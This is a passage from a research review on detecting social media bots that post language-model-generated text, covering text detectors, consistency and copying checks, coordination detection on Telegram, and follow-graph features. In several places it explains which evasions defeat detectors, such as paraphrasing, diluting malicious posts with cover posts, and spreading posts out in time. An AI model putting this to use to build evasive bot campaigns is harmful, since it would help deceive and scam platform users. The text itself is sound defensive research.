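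Fox8 is an easy test in other ways too. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that its bots predate today's models and that researchers found them only because their own posts gave them away. An operator who forgets to filter out refusals has probably put little effort into making the other posts look human. The result is good evidence that averaging can expose careless bots that generate nearly everything they post, but detectors may do much worse against bots whose operators take more care.

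### People who write with AI

Accounts other than bots also post machine-written text. Sun and colleagues applied their detector to about 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share classified as machine-written rose from 1.8% to 37.0% on the blogging site Medium. On the question-and-answer site Quora, it rose from 2.1% to a peak of 39.0% in August 2023, then fell to about 20%. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%.

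The rise on Medium and Quora began in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and is far too large to be a detection error, since the detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of human posts written before 2022. The Reddit figure is much less certain, because the false positive rate there was 1.7%, so more than half of the comments flagged in 2024 may have been written by people. The detector could also have missed many machine-written comments, given its AUC of 0.60 on Trokhymovych and colleagues' imitations. Sun and colleagues left out posts under 150 characters, on which accuracy was about 94%, compared with over 98% on longer ones, so their results apply better to essays and long answers than to the short posts typical of X.

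Many of the people behind these posts presumably wanted help with their writing. Medium allows this if authors disclose it, but Sun and colleagues found that only 0.81% of authors did. Dawkins and colleagues note that AI writing tools are valuable to people writing in a language they don't know well, and that detectors can wrongly flag some groups more often than others.

False alarms also occur when nobody has used AI. Yang and Menczer averaged the OpenAI detector's scores for each account and found a threshold that separated the fox8 bots from human accounts with an F1 of 0.84. They applied it to 1,986 Twitter accounts chosen at random in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets in English.

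The human accounts in the fox8 dataset posted their tweets years before ChatGPT existed, so the AUC of 0.989 measures how well bots can be distinguished from people who could not have used it. No published test appears to compare bots with people who use it now. When people also post generated text, even a perfect machine-text detector would be a poor bot detector. Suppose that 2% of accounts are bots that post generated text, and that one person in ten uses a language model for most of their posts. Of every 1,000 accounts, the detector would correctly identify 118 as posting machine text, and 98 of those would belong to people.

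## Detectors that look for inconsistency, copying or coordination

Because writing style can't separate bots from people when both publish generated text, some detectors compare posts with one another. They check whether an account's posts are consistent, whether someone else published the same words earlier, or whether other accounts are promoting the same message.

### Posts that do not fit together

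Lei, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *BIC*, reasoned that an account mixing stolen harmless tweets with a few malicious ones should be less consistent than a genuine user's. Their detector uses RoBERTa to turn the profile description and up to 200 tweets into one vector each. A transformer, a network made of the same kind of layers as BERT, then calculates an attention weight for every pair of texts. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight that text *i* gives to text *j* is

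*a_ij* = e^(*q_i*·*k_j*) / (e^(*q_i*·*k_1*) + … + e^(*q_i*·*k_N*))

Here *q_i* and *k_j* are lists of numbers that the layer derives from the two texts, and *N* is the number of texts. For the invented gardener's account, with a description and ten posts, the weights form an 11-by-11 table. The layer might put most of the investment post's weight on the false polling notice, and most of the weight for the tomato and soup posts on each other.

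BIC shrinks the table to a fixed size by dividing it into blocks and keeping the largest weight in each. A learned formula turns the remaining weights into a consistency vector. The final classifier takes this vector along with summaries of the account's text and of its neighbours in the follow graph.

Saying that the weights measure "consistency" is an interpretation, because BIC is trained only on the labels "bot" and "human". A high weight means that one text strongly influences another's new vector, but the two texts may differ in meaning. The weights may also reflect how much an account has posted, because BIC pads timelines of fewer than 200 tweets with zero vectors.

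On TwiBot-20, BIC was 87.6% accurate, a point better than RGT, the best earlier detector in the comparison. Without the graph part it still reached 85.4%, ten points above RoBERTa's 75.5%. The 85.4% may not come from text alone, which would make it weaker evidence for comparing tweets. BIC's text and graph summaries exchange information twice before the final step. According to the paper's description of the test, Lei and colleagues removed the graph summary only at that final step, when the text summary had already absorbed some of it. A table caption suggests instead that they left out the whole graph module. In the one account whose exchange they examined in detail, the graph supplied roughly 95% or more of the new text summary.

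None of the main experiments removes the consistency vector alone, so its contribution is unknown. Lei and colleagues did cluster accounts using only that vector, and on TwiBot-20 the clusters matched the labels with a score of 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match.

They also tested BIC on newer accounts, 5,000 bots and 5,000 humans connected with the pandemic, from the data behind TwiBot-22. On the test accounts, BIC was 67.25% accurate and RGT 66.95%, a difference of six accounts in 2,000. The F1 scores were further apart, at 0.678 and 0.645. If half of the test accounts were bots, these figures imply that BIC caught 69% of the bots and flagged 34% of the humans, while RGT caught 60% and flagged 26%. BIC flagged more accounts of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart, since in the normal model both detectors separate bots from humans by about 0.9 standard deviations.

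Lei and colleagues' own evidence that bots steal tweets is one example account. They show the tweets and attention tables of a genuine user, a traditional bot that repeats similar spam, and an "advanced bot" whose table looks less consistent. For the general claim they cite Cresci, whose caption describes the theft of names and profile pictures.

Real people change the subject too. A teacher may post about lessons, a football club and a charity appeal in one afternoon, and an account that a family shares will vary even more. Multiple-instance learning needs at least one suspicious post to flag an account, but a consistency check can flag one for variety alone. Lei and colleagues warn that BIC may classify unusual individuals as bots, and they recommend that users and experts supervise it. They don't report how often it flags people with varied timelines. If BIC kept the rates above on a population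 with 14% bots, about three quarters of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

A check for inconsistency probably works better against copied cover posts than against generated ones, because posts copied from many strangers differ in subject and style, while a language model can write every post in the voice of one person, such as a gardener.

BotMoE, by Liu and colleagues, looks instead for inconsistency between summaries of an account's text, its metadata and its place in the follow graph, on the theory that bots rarely disguise all three equally well. But it averages the vectors of all the account's tweets before comparing, so the harmless posts have already diluted the malicious ones.

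Comparing an account with its own past is fairer to people whose posts have always varied. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, which searches a timeline for sudden changes in how predictable the text is or how its sentences are built. Such a change can mean that the owner has sold the account or handed it over to software, but it can also mean that an organisation has hired a new press officer or that someone has started drafting posts with a language model.

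*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) describes COMPA, a system that finds hijacked accounts by building a profile of each account's usual behaviour and grouping similar messages from different accounts. It requires both a departure from the profile and similar messages elsewhere, because one person's change of habits doesn't produce matching messages on dozens of other accounts. On Twitter, 966,306 messages violated the profiles of the accounts that sent them. COMPA formed 374,920 groups of messages with similar text and attributed 9,362 of these groups, from 343,229 accounts, to hijacking. The method is less suited to an account that has mixed harmless and malicious posts from its first day, because its profile already includes both.

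### Searching for the original

If a detector finds the original of a copied cover post, the match is evidence of copying, however harmless the wording is. A single changed word or shortened link can defeat exact matching, but near-duplicate matching allows for small differences. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two posts share divided by the number that occur in either.

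Suppose a real gardener writes "My tomato seedlings finally came up this morning" and a bot posts the same sentence with "week" in place of "morning". The posts share seven of the nine distinct words they contain between them, so their similarity is 0.78. If a language model instead rewrites the sentence as "At last the tomatoes I sowed are sprouting today", the two posts share no words and their similarity is 0.

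Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots*, applied this measure to 720 million tweets from 2016 to 2018, which covered most Greek-speaking users. They counted two tweets as a copy event if their similarity was at least 0.7 and they appeared within about ten minutes of each other. They found 3.7 million such events involving 71,669 users. To remove coincidences, they kept only accounts with at least 100 tweets a year, of which at least 5% were copies, leaving 15,433 accounts. The 1,850 they analysed as bots apparently came from a stricter cut-off.

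Some of these accounts were plainly automated. One group used the names of Greek universities and reposted the universities' announcements, and another recycled football betting tips with identical spelling mistakes. Nineteen accounts with women's names and stock photographs posted 272,000 tweets promoting one website. Botometer returned scores for 1,414 of the 1,850 accounts and put only 595 (42%) in the upper half of its scale. No independent labels exist to settle the disagreement between the two methods. Shevtsov and colleagues acknowledge that 384,000 copied tweets sent through Twitter's ordinary website may be false positives.

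The ten-minute window kept the work manageable. Comparing every pair among 720 million tweets would take about 260 quadrillion comparisons, while comparing only tweets sent close together takes a few trillion. Even so, a single machine needed nine hours to process one month of data with a ten-minute window and 34 hours with a twenty-minute one. The window suits botnets whose accounts publish the same text at about the same time, but it misses the match when a bot copies a stranger's remark from last year.

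A search for older originals also needs nearly all of the platform's posts. With a random 1% sample, researchers examining an account with 20 copied posts have about an 18% chance of holding at least one of the originals. If the original is missing but two bots copied it, the earlier bot will look like its author.

Scam bots on YouTube copy or reword comments from the same video, so a detector can usually limit its search for the original to that video. For *Evolving Bots*, Na, Cho and Shin (2023) collected 22.5 million comments on 45,322 videos and trained a version of RoBERTa on them. They used it to turn each comment into a vector and treated comments that clustered closely as possible copies. They then crawled the profile pages of the accounts that posted these comments and checked the links there against databases of scam sites.

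They confirmed 1,134 bots working for 72 scam campaigns, with comments on almost a third of the videos. The scam links were on the bots' profile pages, so the comments themselves contained no malicious text, as in the Star Wars botnet. In 97% of the clusters that contained a confirmed bot, the crawl also included an apparent original comment by someone else. These originals averaged 707 likes, while the bots' versions averaged 27.

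On 24,706 hand-labelled comments, the clustering had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.72. The recall probably overstates how well the clustering finds heavily reworded comments, because Na and colleagues drew the labelled comments from clusters they had formed by word overlap. A paraphrase that shared few words with its original was unlikely to be among them.

Similarity alone was weak evidence that an account was a scam bot. The crawler visited the profiles of about 308,000 accounts, 2.46% of the 12.5 million commenters, and only 0.4% of those visited were confirmed as scam bots. The checks were strict and will have missed some, but many people make the same joke under a popular video, and most of those who did so here were presumably innocent.

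A detector can also check whether an account repeats itself. *Hunting for Spammers* (2015) removes hashtags, links and mentions from an account's tweets and counts two tweets as duplicates if they are more than 90% similar. According to the paper, careful rewording defeats this threshold, and because the method examines only 200 tweets per account, it can miss busy accounts that mostly post harmless tweets as disguise and spam only occasionally. If 1% of an account's posts are malicious, there is a 40% chance that 200 of them include fewer than two malicious ones, which leaves no pair of malicious posts to compare.

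### Accounts that push the same message

Cresci argued in his 2020 survey that bots work in groups to amplify their effect, and that a group leaves more traces than a single well-made account. Detectors that examine groups also have more data to work with. Those that only cluster accounts with similar behaviour need no labelled examples, so they avoid learning one dataset's conventions.

Cresci classified more than 230 detectors published since 2010. New detectors of account groups first outnumbered new detectors of individual accounts in 2018. But every detector that relied only on the language of posts was a supervised classifier that judged accounts one by one. He called unsupervised text analysis of groups "almost unexplored" and attributed this to the habits of separate research communities, in which language researchers train classifiers and network researchers study graphs.

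Researchers have studied coordination detection a good deal. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) linked Twitter accounts that posted similar text within ten seconds of each other. When the researchers required two such pairs of posts before linking accounts, some groups disappeared. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) allowed a whole day between similar texts, then removed weak links and poorly connected accounts to limit false positives. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined shared wording with shared hashtags, links, retweeted accounts and images. It left out accounts connected to fewer than five distinct items of a given kind, so an account that joined a campaign only once or twice could be excluded before the analysis.

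These studies describe real platforms, where nobody has a complete list of the coordinated accounts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tests detectors against known answers by adding invented campaigns to real Telegram data. The real data are 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels. For each channel, a language model wrote ten cover posts a day in the style of a real channel, and either one or four posts a day that pushed a fictional claim.

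Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five ways of linking channels. The table gives the AUC for separating campaign channels from real ones, first for campaigns that suit the detector and then for campaigns that don't.

| What the detector matches | Favourable campaign | AUC | Unfavourable campaign | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own paraphrase | 0.36–0.53 |
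| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About 0.5 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Paraphrases that name an invented organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day, vague claim | 0.87–0.94 |

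Matching posts by meaning worked best. It uses a model that gives an English sentence and its Russian translation similar vectors, and it found campaigns in two languages as easily as those in one. But a detector with an AUC of 0.94 can still perform poorly when few accounts belong to a campaign. For campaigns with one post a day, the ten most suspicious channels included at most one campaign channel on average.

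The scoring formula shows why the quieter campaigns were hard to find. The detector counts the matching posts *c* between two channels that have published *n_i* and *n_j* posts, and calculates the strength of their tie as

*w* = *c* / √(*n_i* *n_j*)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. If two channels publish *n* posts each, and each of the *m* campaign posts on one has a single match on the other, the tie between them is *w* = *m*/*n*, which is the malicious share ε. Adding harmless posts therefore still weakens the ties between channels. Four campaign posts out of fourteen give ties of 0.29 and a score of about 1.4, while one out of eleven gives ties of 0.09 and a score of about 0.45. In one week of the real data, the median score was 0.14 and one real channel in ten scored above 0.44, so the campaign with one malicious post in eleven would be level with the highest-scoring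 tenth of real channels.

Leaving out the division would not help. In early tests without it, large news channels filled the top of the ranking because they post many similar reports about the same events.

The perfect scores for the louder campaigns may be slightly inflated. One model wrote all the cover posts in reaction to the same day's headlines, so the posts may have resembled one another and helped to link the channels. This resemblance cannot have been the main clue, because the quieter campaigns had the same kind of cover posts and were much harder to find.

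Catching the quieter campaigns also meant flagging many real channels. With the threshold set to find 80% of the campaign channels, the meaning-based detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for any campaign with four posts a day. For the hardest campaign it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 real channels for every eight campaign channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels in a group that the study calls alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The word-based detector had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels in the first weeks of the Iran war. Channels that relayed the same agencies or echoed one another were the most likely to be wrongly flagged, consistent with Cresci's warning that closely coordinated people might look automated.

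Antonakaki and Ioannidis then put the same campaigns into a simulated Telegram, where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The meaning-based detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61. One cause was that each campaign channel now published about 45 cover posts a day, which by the formula above would lower its score to about 0.4. The larger cause was that the simulated ordinary channels had a median score of 6.1, about 40 times the median for real channels, because they all reacted to the same news in the style of one model. Real platforms could move in this direction if people come to rely on the same few models for their own posts, though nobody has measured how far they have already moved.

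In the simulation, some ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector wrongly flagged several of these channels. A detector that compares only the content of posts can't distinguish the people a campaign has persuaded from the accounts that belong to it.

Some scam campaigns can't avoid repeating a contact, because they have to tell victims where to go next. The scam replies that Akhtar and colleagues collected on X had few words in common, but many gave the same contact. Among the fake support accounts, 80 email addresses or other contacts each appeared in replies from at least five accounts, and 20 appeared in replies from at least ten. No two of the harmless freelancers shared a contact. Cover posts and paraphrasing don't affect this clue, but most accounts in the fake gift campaigns gave no shared address because they asked victims to send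 a private message. Political campaigns don't need to give an address either.

The survey of abuse detection also describes BotHash, which needs no training and compares simplified descriptions of accounts by searching for their nearest neighbours. Its reported success against bots that use current language models is encouraging, but *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* argues that bot benchmarks often inflate results by choosing their human accounts at random. It recommends testing on people who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. The Telegram results suggest that this would be a much harder test.

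### Follow links and account history

Detectors can also use evidence from outside the posts, such as who follows whom. Without the follow graph, BotRGCN's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell by about three points. Katyal's *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* describes network structure as something a language model "cannot rewrite cheaply". But BotRGCN lost up to 14 points when Feng and colleagues had language models change the bots' follow links. A bot can easily change whom it follows, though getting real people to follow it is harder.

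Operators can also buy followers. Akhtar and colleagues found that the typical follower of a fake support account had posted about one tweet and followed nearly 250 accounts. Such a cluster should stand out in a follow graph. By January 2025, though, many of the fake support accounts still on X had lost most of these followers. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate separation to avoid detection, but X may instead have removed the followers. Either way, a graph collected ten months later would have missed the evidence.

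Account age can help identify malicious bots, since about 82% of the malicious accounts in the same study dated from 2023 or later. But 53% of the freelancers who offered harmless services had also joined since 2023, so a rule based on age alone would flag many of them. The other 18% of the malicious accounts were older, some from as early as 2009. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that these may have been dormant or repurposed, and they describe marketplaces that sell and manage ready-made accounts.

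Hijacked accounts are even harder for a metadata-based detector to catch, because their history is genuine. Many of the accounts that delivered Golbeck's bought retweets were probably hijacked. Detecting the change would require comparing an account's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, as COMPA does.

Combining kinds of evidence helps somewhat. Akhtar and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the scam accounts from the freelancers. Its F1 was 0.88 with all features, 0.85 without the vectors that represent the wording of replies, and 0.67 when the type of contact and the device were also removed. RoBERTa, given only the text, averaged 0.82, but its results varied widely between runs. The classifiers received one reply from each account, written in response to the researchers' bait, so the test contained no cover posts and doesn't show how well the combination would work when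 accounts also publish them.

### What researchers can still collect

Most of these methods need posts from other accounts, and outsiders can now collect fewer of them. Shevtsov and colleagues could collect nearly all Greek-language posts on Twitter through its official API. Twitter ended free API access in 2023, and a comparable crawl of X would now be very expensive.

Decoys like the one Akhtar and colleagues ran on X still work on a small scale. They collected only 100 recent replies per account, partly because X limited the number of requests. They left out graph neural networks because usually only the platform has data on an account's wider neighbourhood. A government agency or a fact-checking group would face the same restriction.

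Na and colleagues collected YouTube comments with a program that operated a web browser as a visitor would. It collected at most 1,000 comments per video, in YouTube's ranking order, so it would miss bots whose comments ranked low.

Telegram is more open. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used its official interface to download every message still available from six months of posts in their chosen public channels. For each message they recorded the text, the time, and the numbers of views, replies and reactions. A forwarded message also carries the identity and time of the original, so open copying is easy to trace. The data didn't include private groups or subscribers' identities. The view counts date from September 2026, more than a year after the posts, and don't show how many people saw a message while a campaign was under way.

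Sharing the data is also difficult. Antonakaki and Ioannidis published message identifiers without the texts, so anyone repeating the study has to download the messages again and will miss any that channels have since deleted. Reliable labels are even scarcer. In 2020, Cresci welcomed Twitter's practice of releasing data on accounts it had linked to information operations. Telegram publishes no lists of removed accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that published lists over-represent the kinds of campaign that platforms already know how to find.
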